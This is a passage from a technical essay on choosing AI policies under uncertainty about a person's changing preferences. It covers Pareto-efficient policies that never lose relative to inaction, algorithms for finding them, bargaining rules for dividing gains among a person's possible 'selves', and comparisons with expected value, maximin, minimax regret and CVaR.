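The proof that a ParetoUD policy is efficient among all policies still works if "all policies" means all deterministic policies. But a mixture can dominate a deterministic policy that is efficient in this narrower sense. If we add an option D to the table with gains of 3 and 2.5, neither A nor B dominates it, but a coin toss between A and B does, with gains of 3.5 and 2.5. Maximizing a weighted sum alone will never select D, because the coin toss always scores higher than D, and either A or B scores at least as high as the coin toss. Finding D requires constraints,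 such as a gain of at least 2 under both reward functions.

Computation also becomes harder. According to Röpke and colleagues, a solver can find the best randomised policy under such constraints in time that grows polynomially with the size of a known, finite model. For deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Röpke and colleagues report that mixed-integer programming, which restricts some variables to whole numbers, still works well in practice.

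### Mapping all the efficient policies that pass

The linear programme returns one policy for each set of weights. Developers who don't want to commit to weights may prefer to see every ParetoUD policy before choosing. These are the efficient policies with no negative gain, as proved at the start, so developers can find them by mapping the Pareto front and removing the part that fails the test. In the example, the front consists of two straight lines, from B to A and from A to C. The part that passes ends a quarter of the way from A to C, at (6.75, 0).

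Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, trace the front by moving between neighbouring policies. In the problems they consider, the achievable totals form a many-sided solid whose corners belong to deterministic policies. They prove that two corners joined by an edge almost always belong to policies that differ in a single state, and that one can reach every corner of the front by moving along its edges. Their algorithm works as follows:

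1. Choose any positive weights and solve the resulting ordinary MDP, which gives one corner of the front.
2. Evaluate every policy that differs from this one in a single state, and discard those that another of them dominates.
3. Work out which edges and faces at the current corner belong to the front, using only the remaining policies.
4. Move to the new corners on those edges and faces, and repeat until there are none left.

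Starting from C, this search would find A, then B, and stop. It solves an MDP only once and then just evaluates policies, which takes less computation. Optimistic linear support, an older method, solves a new MDP for every corner it finds, and it finds only corners. That can be a serious limitation for UD. In the case with gains of (9, −3) and (−3, 9), both corners fail, and the Pareto efficient policies that pass all lie on the edge between them.

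Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on random problems with 5 or 8 states, 5 to 7 actions and three reward functions, and it recovered the whole front every time. These problems are tiny. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, each corner has $S(A-1)$ neighbouring policies to evaluate. If each of the 20,000 situations in the earlier model counts as a state, five actions give 80,000 policies per corner, and there may be many corners.

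The proofs don't carry over directly to a DR-MDP. Li and colleagues assume an endless, discounted problem that could start in any state, while Bob always starts in the natural state. Bob's case is also one of the exceptions to their result about neighbours. All his policies lie on a single straight line, and the policies at its two ends (never influencing him and always influencing him) differ in more than one situation. Such coincidences almost never occur with randomly generated rewards, but they might when people fill in the reward tables with round numbers.

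Luo and Pappas prove similar results for long-run average costs. They also show that special structure can eliminate most of the computation. In their example, a sensor uses energy each time it transmits a measurement, and every corner of the front is a rule that transmits once the error exceeds a threshold. They can calculate the front from the thresholds without solving any MDP. A threshold rule might suit a reminder app, but it would be hard to find one for an open-ended assistant.

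### Searching from reference points

Röpke and colleagues divide the search for the front into a series of constrained problems. Their algorithm, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), begins with a box that contains every efficient vector of totals. It picks a reference point in the box and uses a solver to look for an efficient policy that beats this point under every reward function. If the solver finds one, IPRO discards the region that the new policy dominates. It also discards the region that would dominate the new policy, because no policy can achieve the totals there. If the solver finds none, IPRO discards everything above the reference point. It repeats this until no undiscovered efficient policy can be further than a chosen tolerance $\tau$ from one it has found.

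One of the solvers they describe treats the reference point as a set of lower limits and maximises the sum of the rewards. If the reference point is inaction's totals, this is the linear programme above with equal weights, so a developer who wants just one ParetoUD policy needs only one query. However, the solver requires an improvement of at least $\tau$ under every reward function, so it would reject a policy with gains of 5 and 0, which passes UD. Setting the reference point $\tau$ below inaction's totals corrects this.

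Mapping the whole front takes far more queries. Suppose that $k_j$ intervals of width $\tau$ cover the range of totals under reward function $j$. Röpke and colleagues prove that IPRO needs at most

$$\prod_j k_j - \prod_j (k_j - 1)$$

queries. With ten intervals each, this is 19 for two reward functions, 271 for three and about 6.5 billion for ten. The last figure is a worst case, but every reachable cognitive state adds a reward function, and a person could easily have more than ten.

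An approximate map of the front also doesn't guarantee that a policy on it passes the test. The policy with gains of 6.81 and −0.08 is efficient and within 0.1 of the passing policy at (6.75, 0), but it fails. Developers therefore have to test the policy they intend to use.

### Meeting a target instead of maximising

Someone who cares more about passing the test than about efficiency can drop the maximisation. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes agents that aim for an acceptable set of results, called an aspiration. One example is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent must choose a policy whose expected totals fall inside the set. UD fits this form if the set contains all totals at least as high as inaction's, up to some ceiling.

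The method requires a finite, known model in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. A finite-horizon DR-MDP satisfies this once the step number is part of the state. For $d$ reward functions, the agent starts with $d + 1$ reference policies and calculates what each would achieve from every state. Mixtures of these policies give a range of totals that the agent is sure it can still reach. At each step, it chooses action probabilities and a target for what should follow each action, so that the targets average to its current one. When it sees the next state, it sets a new target for the remaining steps in the same way. For example, if the person is equally likely to end up in either of two cognitive states, the agent may aim 2 points above its target in one and 2 points below in the other, provided it can reach both. Because every target remains achievable, the expected total at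 the start is inside the acceptable set.

Preparation time is proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. The reference policies cover only part of what the agent could achieve, but this approximation is safe for UD. The agent may overlook some passing policies, but if its model is correct, it never mistakes a failing policy for a passing one. An approximation that included totals the agent couldn't achieve would not give this guarantee.

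This approach can be inefficient, since other policies may dominate a policy inside the set. Dima and colleagues accept this deliberately. They worry that an agent that maximises a slightly wrong objective will take extreme actions, so they use the remaining freedom to favour more cautious ones. The four-option example gives their view some support. The maximising solution, (6.75, 0), has no margin under $\theta_2$, whereas A has a margin of 1 point and gives up only 0.75 under $\theta_1$.

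### Training large models

For a language model, developers can't list the situations. They can use policy gradients, which means running the model, estimating how small changes to its parameters would change its expected reward, and adjusting the parameters accordingly. A common way to include constraints is to add each gain to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda_\phi \geq 0$:

$$\sum_\phi w_\phi\, EU_\phi(\pi) + \sum_\phi \lambda_\phi \big[EU_\phi(\pi) - EU_\phi(\pi_{\text{noop}})\big].$$

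Training alternates between improving the policy for the current multipliers and updating the multipliers. A multiplier rises when its gain is negative and falls when its gain is positive, but never goes below zero.

In the example with four options, this procedure doesn't settle on one policy. The multiplier for $\theta_2$ rises to about 1.25, which matches the multiplier from the linear programme. Just below that value, the best policy is C, whose gain of −3 pushes the multiplier up by three units. Just above it, the best policy is A, whose gain of 1 pushes the multiplier down by one unit. So training produces C once for every three rounds of A. The average over the whole run is the correct mixture, but the last version could be C. To use the average, the developers would have to keep the earlier versions and assign one at random to each user. A neural network changes more gradually and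 may settle on a mixture, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Röpke and colleagues train neural networks with a different objective. With inaction as the reference point, it becomes

$$\min_\phi c_\phi G_\phi + \rho \sum_\phi c_\phi G_\phi,$$

where $G_\phi$ is the gain under $\phi$, $c_\phi$ is a positive scaling factor and $\rho$ is a small number. If $\rho$ is zero, the best policy always passes, because inaction scores 0 and any failing policy scores less. But the objective can't then tell gains of (1, 2) from gains of (1, 1), so the result may be inefficient. If $\rho$ is above zero, the best policy is efficient but may fail. With scaling factors of 1 and $\rho = 0.1$, gains of 30 and −1 score $-1 + 2.9 = 1.9$, which beats inaction. A smaller $\rho$ reduces this risk, and developers can check for it afterwards.

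They tested IPRO with three learning algorithms on three benchmarks: a submarine looking for treasure, a cart collecting ore, and a task of getting close to four balls at once. On the submarine problem, which has two objectives, two of the algorithms found the entire front in every run. Methods that rely on weighted sums missed parts of it, because the policies were deterministic and the front contained points like D. On the task with four objectives, the furthest efficient point that IPRO had missed was about 3 points away with the best algorithm and 15 with the worst. These are small problems with clear rewards, so the results are little evidence of how well IPRO would work for a chatbot with dozens of reward functions.

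An imperfect search can still guarantee that its policy is close to Pareto efficient. Suppose a solver stops at a passing policy whose weighted sum is within $\epsilon$ of the best that any passing policy can achieve. Any policy that dominates it also passes, so the dominating policy's weighted sum is at most $\epsilon$ higher, and its improvement under $\phi$ is at most $\epsilon / w_\phi$. With weights of 3 and 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, that is 0.1 point under $\theta_1$ or 0.3 under $\theta_2$. Linear programming solvers can calculate such an $\epsilon$, but developers who train a neural network usually can't, because they don't know how good the best policy is.

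Passing the test is easier to check than efficiency. Developers can run any policy and an idle system in the model many times, score the results with each reward function and compare the averages. If a policy narrowly fails, they may be able to repair it. For example, if a policy has gains of 6.7 and −0.1, the system can use A instead one time in eleven, which raises the second gain to zero. Running one policy can't show that it is efficient, because efficiency depends on how it compares with every alternative. For a large model, developers can claim only that the policy passed and that their search found nothing that dominates it. Passing is also harder to confirm for policies that maximise, because they may have a gain of exactly zero, which will look negative in about half of all samples.

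All these methods take the reward functions as given. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) learn several reward functions at once from a person's comparisons, but their proof that this leads to efficient policies assumes that the learned functions match the person's preferences perfectly. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) also let the person answer that two options are incomparable because each is better in some respect. In their model, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum of the differences between the options and on how spread out those differences are. Differences of (2, 2, −1) and (3, 0, 0) have the same sum and the same spread, so the person's answers can't distinguish them. If these were a policy's gains over inaction, the policy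 would fail UD with (2, 2, −1) and pass with (3, 0, 0). Developers who want to apply UD would do better to question the person separately in each cognitive state, as far as they can, than to infer all the reward functions from one set of answers.

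## Choosing among the efficient policies

A developer who has found one ParetoUD policy has usually found one of many. Take the example with four options again, leaving out C for now. A has gains of 6 and 1, B has gains of 1 and 4, and the system may choose between them at random. If it picks A with probability $q$, the gains are

$$G_1 = 1 + 5q, \qquad G_2 = 4 - 3q.$$

Every $q$ from 0 to 1 gives a policy that passes the test. These policies are all efficient, because raising $q$ helps under $\theta_1$ and hurts under $\theta_2$. To pick one, developers need a further principle for dividing the gains.

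Carroll and colleagues choose arbitrarily among the efficient policies. For later work they suggest a social choice function (a rule that turns several people's preferences into one decision), which could share the gains over inaction fairly among the selves. They see an advantage in requiring only efficiency, since nobody then has to put the reward functions on a common scale. But developers still have to deploy one policy. If they use a linear programme, they have to enter weights, and weights of 1 and 1 already set an exchange rate between the selves. Developers can also use the arbitrary choice to serve their own interests. If B earns the company more, they can choose B and truthfully call it ParetoUD.

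### Three ways to divide the gains

The simplest rule gives both reward functions equal weight and maximises $G_1 + G_2 = 5 + 2q$, which selects A. Another rule makes the gains equal, which requires $1 + 5q = 4 - 3q$, so $q = 3/8$ and both gains are 2.875.

A third rule comes from bargaining theory, where the mathematician John Nash proposed maximising the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. That fallback is called the disagreement point. With inaction as the disagreement point, the product is

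$$(1 + 5q)(4 - 3q) = 4 + 17q - 15q^2,$$

which is highest at $q = 17/30$.

If the person in state $\theta_2$ had given every score on a scale ten times as large, A's gains would be 6 and 10, and B's would be 1 and 40.

| Rule | Probability of A | Gains | With $\theta_2$'s scores ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 6 and 1 | Switches to B |
| Equal gains | 3/8 | 2.875 and 2.875 | Only inaction makes the gains equal |
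| Nash product | 17/30 | 3.83 and 2.30 | Probability of A stays at 17/30 |

The Nash solution stays the same because the change multiplies every product by ten. The equal-gains rule no longer works, since every option except inaction now gives $\theta_2$ the larger number. Developers could repair it by maximising the smaller of the two gains, which also gives 3/8 on the original scale. On the new scale, the repaired rule selects A, while the same rescaling moves the equal-weights rule towards B.

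*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the Nash solution to someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, treating the theories as the bargainers. One of its results gives a quick check on the figure of 17/30. If the line through A and B is extended in both directions, one of the gains reaches zero at (7.67, 0) and the other at (0, 4.6). With equal weights, the Nash solution is the midpoint of these two points, (3.83, 2.30). If the midpoint were not between A and B, the solution would be whichever of A and B was nearer to it.

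### What inaction does to a bargain

Moral theories have no obvious disagreement point, because no particular outcome follows if bargaining between them fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory and "doing nothing". Developers who use UD have already chosen inaction as the disagreement point, and UD is the usual condition that no party accepts a deal worse than that point.

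The baseline matters more here than in the test because the size of each gain now counts as well as its sign. Suppose doing nothing would be 5 points worse under $\theta_1$ than the example assumes. The gains are then 11 and 1 from A, and 6 and 4 from B. Both policies still pass the test and the equal-weights rule still selects A, but the Nash solution's probability of A drops from 17/30 to 1/15. That drop makes sense in ordinary bargaining, because a party that stands to gain little from a deal can hold out for better terms. It is harder to defend between the selves of one person with depression, where the self that would suffer most without help would concede the most. That self still gains 6.33 points over inaction, but somebody who thinks help should go first to those in the greatest need will not want to use the Nash product.

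How the developers divide up the system's work also affects the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a budget either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to two moral theories that disagree on both choices. One gives most weight to the budget, and the other to the killing. If she applies Nash bargaining to each choice separately, the solution is to toss a fair coin for each, which on their numbers gives an average of 0 under both theories. If she applies it to the two choices together, she lets two die and gives to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 under both. Developers should therefore apply the rule to totals over the whole horizon and not step by step. Even then, one assistant that handles both diet and career may reach a different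 compromise from two assistants that handle one each, and it isn't obvious which choices should be grouped together.

The Nash solution can also assign people one option or the other by lottery instead of giving each person a compromise between them. In the example, 17 people out of 30 get A and the rest get B. The product depends only on expected gains, so the rule ranks this lottery equal to a policy that gives everyone 3.83 and 2.30 for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this counts against the rule. They suspect that people who want to split a donation between two causes would not be just as happy to toss a coin to decide which cause gets the whole sum.

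### Comparing points between selves

A rule should ignore $\theta_2$'s larger scores if they only reflect a different way of using numbers, but ignoring them loses information about the stakes if they reflect how much more is at stake in that state. The Nash solution gives 17/30 in both cases, even if the choice between A and B is trivial for one self and life-changing for the other.

Comparisons between selves are disputed, but two states of one person seem easier to compare than two people. Diana has been both tired and energised, and can remember each state when in the other. Developers could ask her in both states to score something familiar, such as a headache, and then rescale the scores so that the headache gets the same score in both. This assumes that a headache is equally bad in both states, which may be false, but it is a smaller assumption than assuming that the raw scores are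 already comparable. Memory is a less reliable guide after a deep change, such as a conversion, because the person describing the earlier life is the one who has changed.

Developers may not need an exact exchange rate. A weighted sum selects A as long as a point under $\theta_2$ is worth less than 5/3 of a point under $\theta_1$, so developers who are confident the rate is below that threshold can choose A without estimating it more precisely.

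Another approach rescales the reward functions so that they all have the same spread. If we divide each gain by the largest available under that reward function, A scores 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and B scores 0.17 + 1 = 1.17. A wins, and multiplying $\theta_2$'s scores by ten has no effect. However, an option nobody would choose can change the spread. If we add one with gains of −50 and 0, and measure each spread from worst to best, the spread under $\theta_1$ grows from 6 to 56, A's score falls to 0.36, and B wins with 1.02. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread over efficient options only, which would exclude options like this one. In 2019 they tentatively preferred this version of equal spreads to bargaining, but in the abstract of the published version of their paper they call the choice between the two an open question.

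### Selves that never meet

Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher can't negotiate, because at most one of them will ever exist. This undermines one of the two usual arguments for the Nash solution, that rational bargainers who trade offers would arrive at it. The other argument derives the solution from conditions that a reasonable division should satisfy, so it doesn't require negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt similarly call bargaining between moral theories "only metaphorical" and judge the Nash solution by its results.

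The conditions are also open to dispute. One requires the solution to stay the same when options it didn't select are removed. If option C, with gains of 9 and −3, is available again, the Nash solution still picks A with probability 17/30. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution drops this condition and gives each self the same fraction of the most it could get. Without C, it picks A with probability 10/19. With C available, mixing in some of it raises the largest gain available under $\theta_1$ from 6 to 6.75, and the probability of A rises to 4/7. People's intuitions differ on whether a self deserves more because it could have had more.

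Symmetry is more doubtful for one person's possible selves than for separate bargainers. In Taylor's case, encouraging cooking has gains of 10, 10 and 1 for the undecided self, the cook and the teacher, while encouraging teaching has gains of 10, 4 and 3. The Nash product of all three selves' gains is highest when the system encourages cooking with probability 5/12. A fair division normally protects someone who would otherwise get too little, but if the system encourages cooking, the teacher never exists, and the undecided Taylor likes both careers equally.

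One could respond by counting only the selves that a policy creates. Cooking then scores 10 with the resulting cook, teaching scores 3 with the resulting teacher, and the system encourages cooking. This has some appeal in Taylor's case, where nobody loses compared with inaction. It also rewards the system for creating whichever self is easier to please, which is the problem with final reward. The UD constraint limits the damage, but the system would still have a reason to steer people within that limit. Counting selves that never exist may be awkward but worthwhile if it removes that reason.

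### Counting the same self twice

A modeller can describe a person with two cognitive states or with two hundred. UD and efficiency don't depend on the number of states if the extra ones are exact copies, because each copy only repeats an existing inequality, but rules for dividing the gains can depend on it heavily.

Suppose the modeller splits $\theta_2$ into a morning version and an evening version with identical scores. A now totals 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 and B totals 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so the equal-weights rule switches to B. The Nash product becomes $(1 + 5q)(4 - 3q)^2$, and its peak moves from $q = 17/30$ to $q = 14/45$, with gains of about 2.56 and 3.07. The equal-gains rule stays at $q = 3/8$. Near-duplicates have almost the same effect as exact ones, and they are harder to spot when the cognitive states are learned from data.

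Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid the problem by attaching a weight $p_i$ to each party and maximising

$$\prod_i G_i^{\,p_i}.$$

If $\theta_2$ has a weight of one half, its morning and evening versions get a quarter each. Since $x^{1/4} \cdot x^{1/4} = x^{1/2}$, the solution returns to 17/30. Splitting the weight this way also fixes the weighted sum.

Developers then have to choose the weights. For moral theories, the weights are the person's credences, meaning how likely she thinks each theory is to be true. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops a bargaining approach that also ties a theory's share of resources to credence in it. Credences have no obvious equivalent for selves, since neither the cook nor the teacher is the "true" Taylor. Weighting each state by the probability of reaching it would let a system raise its score by making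 agreeable states more likely, because that probability depends on the policy. Using the probabilities under inaction avoids this incentive but gives no weight to states that only the system can bring about. The self in such a state can still veto a policy under UD but has no influence on how the gains are divided. Developers could instead group similar states and weight the groups equally. The weights would then depend on which states count as similar, not on how many states there are.

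### Selves with different beliefs

So far the weights have stayed fixed. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that fixed weights can be inefficient when a machine serves parties who have different beliefs. In its example, a robot divides a cake between two people. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. The first person thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. The second thinks the opposite. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Both prefer what is in effect a bet, in which the robot gives the whole cake to the first person if it looks red and to the second if it looks green, because each then expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$.

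Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal for two such parties only if it maximises a sum in which party $j$'s expected utility at each step, calculated with $j$'s own beliefs, has the weight

$$w^j \cdot \mathbb{P}^j(\text{observations so far} \mid \text{actions so far}).$$

The first factor is the weight the parties agreed on at the start. The second is the probability $j$ assigned to what the machine has since observed. If the starting weights are equal and the cake looks red, the weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, so giving the first person everything scores 27 and sharing scores 20. As evidence arrives, priority therefore shifts towards whoever predicted it better. This follows from efficiency alone, without any assumption that good forecasters deserve more.

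When the parties share the same beliefs, the second factor is the same for both and the weights stay fixed. This applies to a DR-MDP because it has a single transition function, which every $EU_\theta$ uses, even for a self whose beliefs about the world are wildly mistaken. Influenced Bob's theories may affect the scores he gives, but they don't affect the probabilities in the calculation.

Developers could change this by calculating each self's expected utility with that self's beliefs. If the conspiracy theories made false predictions, priority would then shift towards natural Bob, which many people would welcome. But accurate predictions aren't evidence of better values, and a cynic with unpleasant aims might forecast very well. Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, whereas selves often differ because the later one has learned something. Critch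 notes that in such cases one party would treat the other's beliefs as useful information, so it seems better to add that information to the shared model than to let the selves bet on it.

UD can also allow a bet that leaves both people worse off on average. Suppose the "do nothing" action splits the cake. Each person expects, by their own beliefs, to gain 7 from the bet, so it passes the test. But if the cake looks red half the time, each gets 15 on average, which is 5 less than if the robot had done nothing. If the same probabilities are used for everyone, two selves can't both appear to gain merely because they disagree about the odds, although the shared probabilities can still be wrong.

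## Other ways to decide under reward uncertainty

UD rejects any policy with an expected loss under any reward function, however unlikely the function or small the loss. Most other rules accept a loss under one function if there is enough to gain under another. For example, suppose an agent can do nothing or take option D, which gains 10 under $\theta_1$ and loses 1 under $\theta_2$. Any chance of taking D means an expected loss under $\theta_2$, so UD allows only doing nothing, and the agent gives up a possible gain of 10 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

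### Expected value

If developers can say how likely each reward function is, they can maximise the expected value over that probability distribution:

$$\max_\pi \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, EU_\theta(\pi).$$

This rule makes most sense when each user has a fixed reward function that the agent can't find out. Suppose a thousand users split evenly between the two functions. Taking D for everyone gives half of them 5,000 points each and takes 500 points from each of the others, so a company that cares equally about all its users would choose it, as long as a point is worth the same to both groups. For a single user, the rule picks D whenever the probability of $\theta_1$ is above 1/11. Planning is also simple if the agent learns nothing about $\theta$ while it acts, because it can average the functions $R_\theta$ into one and solve an ordinary MDP.

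Expected value therefore fails UD in this example. Developers can add the UD inequalities as constraints, which gives the linear programme for ParetoUD, with the probabilities as weights.

If none of a person's different selves is the true one, $p(\theta)$ can't be the probability that a given self is the true one. Pettigrew's weights for a person's selves can take its place in the formula, but Carroll and colleagues raise two problems with them. First, if the person reconsiders the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce an inconsistent plan. A runner might accept a hard first year for the sake of the second, then give more weight to her tired self and stop before the benefits arrive. Second, the weights may count something the rewards already include. For example, Natural Bob's −100 for conspiracy videos may already reflect how little he wants the system to care about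 a happy conspiracy theorist.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Without probabilities, developers can look at the worst case. Maximin chooses the policy whose lowest total is highest:

$$\max_\pi \min_\theta EU_\theta(\pi).$$

It guarantees a minimum total whichever reward function is right. That guarantee is worth having if all the scores are on one scale with a meaningful zero, such as money. With ordinary reward functions it can go badly wrong, as with option E:

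| | Total under $\theta_1$ | Total under $\theta_2$ | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Maximin picks E, although the person loses 7 points under $\theta_2$ and gains only 2 under $\theta_1$. Randomising doesn't change this. If the agent takes E with probability $e$, the totals are $2e$ under $\theta_1$ and $10 - 7e$ under $\theta_2$. The first is always lower, so $\theta_1$ alone determines the choice. Subtracting 10 from both totals under $\theta_2$ doesn't change how $\theta_2$ ranks the policies, but maximin then picks doing nothing. UD rejects E with or without the subtraction.

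Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one available under the same reward function:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \Big[\max_{\pi'} EU_\theta(\pi') - EU_\theta(\pi)\Big].$$

The quantity in brackets is the regret under $\theta$. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer this rule to maximin because it penalises a policy under a reward function only if some other policy would have done better under that function. The rule also gives a guarantee without using probabilities, since no other policy can beat one with maximum regret $\delta$ by more than $\delta$ under any feasible reward function. Moving the zero point of a reward function doesn't affect regret. In the example with E, the rule takes E with probability 2/9, so the expected loss under $\theta_2$ falls from 7 points to about 1.6, but this still fails UD.

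If the agent takes option D with probability $q$, its regret is $10 - 10q$ under $\theta_1$, where D is best, and $q$ under $\theta_2$, where doing nothing is best. To minimize the larger regret, the agent chooses $q = 10/11$, which makes the two equal and gives an expected loss of 0.91 under $\theta_2$. UD forbids this because it counts losses but not missed gains as violations, while regret counts both equally.

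If the person has one fixed reward function and nobody can ask her about it, taking D seems more sensible than refusing it. The exact probability is less reliable, because it would fall to 1/2 if the scores under $\theta_2$ were on a scale ten times as large.

The policy that minimax regret selects can also depend on options that the agent rejects. In the earlier example with A (gains of 6 and 1), B (1 and 4) and C (9 and −3), minimax regret selects A, whose regret is 3 under both reward functions. Removing C, which neither minimax regret nor UD would select, lowers the highest possible gain under $\theta_1$ from 9 to 6. Minimax regret then selects A with probability 5/8 and B otherwise.

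### The worst part of the distribution

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average result in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Applied to gains $G_\theta$, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \max_\sigma \Big[\sigma - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_\theta p(\theta)\max\big(0,\ \sigma - G_\theta(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

The best $\sigma$ is the gain at the edge of the worst fraction, and the sum measures how far the worse gains fall below it. Suppose $\theta_1$ has probability 95% and $\theta_2$ has 5%. With $\alpha = 10\%$, half of the worst tenth comes from $\theta_2$ and half from $\theta_1$, so D scores $(-1 + 10)/2 = 4.5$ and the agent takes it. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the worst twentieth comes entirely from $\theta_2$, so D scores −1 and the agent does nothing.

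Developers can thus choose how cautious to be with a single number, $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is expected value. Once $\alpha$ is no larger than the probability of the least likely reward function, CVaR equals the smallest gain. Between these extremes, it depends on both the probability and the size of a loss. A percentile criterion, which Regan and Boutilier mention as another way to be less pessimistic than maximin, depends only on the value at the cut-off. A 4% chance of losing 1,000 points leaves the fifth percentile unchanged, but it largely determines the average over the worst 5%.

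Maximising the CVaR of gains is guaranteed to satisfy UD only when $\alpha$ is no larger than the probability of any reward function, which is the cautious extreme. With ten equally likely reward functions, $\alpha$ must be 10% or less. CVaR here averages over the worst reward functions, not the worst outcomes, so even at that setting a policy can do well on average under every reward function and still often turn out badly.

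### Maximising the smallest gain

At that cautious extreme, the rule no longer needs probabilities. It is maximin applied to gains over inaction:

$$\max_\pi \min_\theta \big[EU_\theta(\pi) - EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\big].$$

Any solution is unambiguously desirable. Inaction is one of the available policies, and all its gains are zero, so a solution, which maximizes the smallest gain, can't have a negative gain. The proof works for any baseline policy that the agent could follow itself.

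Like the objective of Röpke and colleagues with $\rho$ set to zero, this rule can return an inefficient policy. If inaction is optimal under some reachable reward function, no policy's smallest gain can exceed zero, so every UD policy is a solution, including inaction. Choosing the solution with the largest sum of gains ensures efficiency, since any policy that dominated it would have a larger sum.

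One can read the rule as a game in which the developer chooses a policy and an opponent chooses weights for the reward functions. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the function with the smallest gain. In 2007 Umar Syed and Robert Schapire described apprenticeship learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's behaviour, as a game of this kind. In their version the reward function is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown, non-negative weights that add up to one. The learner maximises its smallest advantage over the expert. Copying the expert guarantees an advantage of zero, so the learner's best policy is at least as good as the expert's for any weights, and may be better. If we replace the features with the functions $R_\theta$ and the expert with inaction, the two problems have the same form. Carroll and colleagues took the idea of UD from another concept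 in game theory, individual rationality, which requires that no party to a deal would prefer to leave it.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, apply the same construction to a different kind of uncertainty. They assume that the agent knows the reward function but knows the transition probabilities only roughly. If $\rho(\pi, \xi)$ is the return of a policy under the transition function $\xi$, and $\pi_B$ is the policy already in use, they solve

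$$\max_\pi \min_\xi \big[\rho(\pi, \xi) - \rho(\pi_B, \xi)\big].$$

The same argument shows that the result is never worse than $\pi_B$, provided the true transition function is among those considered.

They contrast this with a common test that compares the new policy's worst return with the old policy's best return. In one of their examples, the new policy returns 11 and the old one 10 under one set of transitions, and the returns are −9 and −10 under another. The new policy is 1 point better in both cases, but the test rejects it because −9 is less than 10. The test can even reject the old policy when it is compared with itself. The same problem can arise with uncertain rewards. In the table with E, doing nothing has totals of 0 and 10, so comparing its lowest total with its highest would make it look worse than itself. UD avoids this problem by comparing policies under one reward function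 at a time.

Petrik and colleagues prove that their problem is NP-hard. Even finding the worst transition function for a given policy is hard, because the same $\xi$ must apply to both policies. Uncertain rewards are easier to handle. A gain is linear in the rewards, so with a finite list of reward functions the developers can add one variable $z$ to the earlier linear programme, require every gain to be at least $z$, and maximise $z$.

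### Computing minimax regret

Minimax regret is about as easy when the list of reward functions is short. Developers solve one ordinary MDP per function to find the best possible totals, then one linear programme. Regan and Boutilier deal with a harder case, the imprecise-reward MDP, in which the reward function may be anything in a set $\mathcal{R}$ defined by linear constraints. For instance, a user may have said only that a certain action is worth between −5 and 20 in a certain state. Their method works in rounds:

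1. Choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of reward functions and the best policy for each.
2. Search all of $\mathcal{R}$ for the reward function and rival policy that give the chosen policy the most regret.
3. If this regret is no larger than the maximum found in step 1, stop. Otherwise add the pair to the list and start again.

The second step takes most of the time because it requires solving a mixed-integer programme with a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, replace this programme with many small linear programmes. They call a policy nondominated if it is optimal under at least one feasible reward function, which is different from Pareto efficiency. The rival that causes the most regret must be nondominated, since otherwise some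 other rival would cause more. So developers with a list of the nondominated policies can find, for each one, the reward function that favours it most over the current choice. On small random problems, this took roughly a tenth as long as the original method.

To build the list, the algorithm starts with one nondominated policy and considers changing its action in a single state. If the changed policy has a higher value than every policy on the list under some feasible reward function, the algorithm adds the best policy for that function. When no such change helps, the list is provably complete. Its length depends mainly on how many separate numbers determine the reward function. In problems with 64 states, the average list grew from about 2 policies with two such numbers to 6,116 with eight, and building the longest lists took about 22 hours on average.

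A partial list of policies is often enough. In problems with 256 states and six reward numbers, a list of 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%. Building that list took less than two hours, and each regret calculation then took under half a second.

Computing the smallest gain over the same set $\mathcal{R}$ needs no such list. The comparison policy is always inaction, so an imaginary opponent chooses only the reward function. Linear programming duality then combines the opponent's choice and the developer's into a single linear programme. With minimax regret, the opponent also chooses the rival policy, which makes the general problem NP-hard.

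Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide what to ask the user. Each question has the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least $b$?", and each answer halves a range of possible values. Their best method asks about the uncertain rewards that matter most to the current policy or its strongest alternative. On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. About two thirds of the original uncertainty remained, because most of it didn't affect the choice of policy. In a simulated task of sharing computing resources between two servers, the method asked about 12% of the 900 state–action pairs, while a similar method based on maximin asked about 68% and ended with worse policies.

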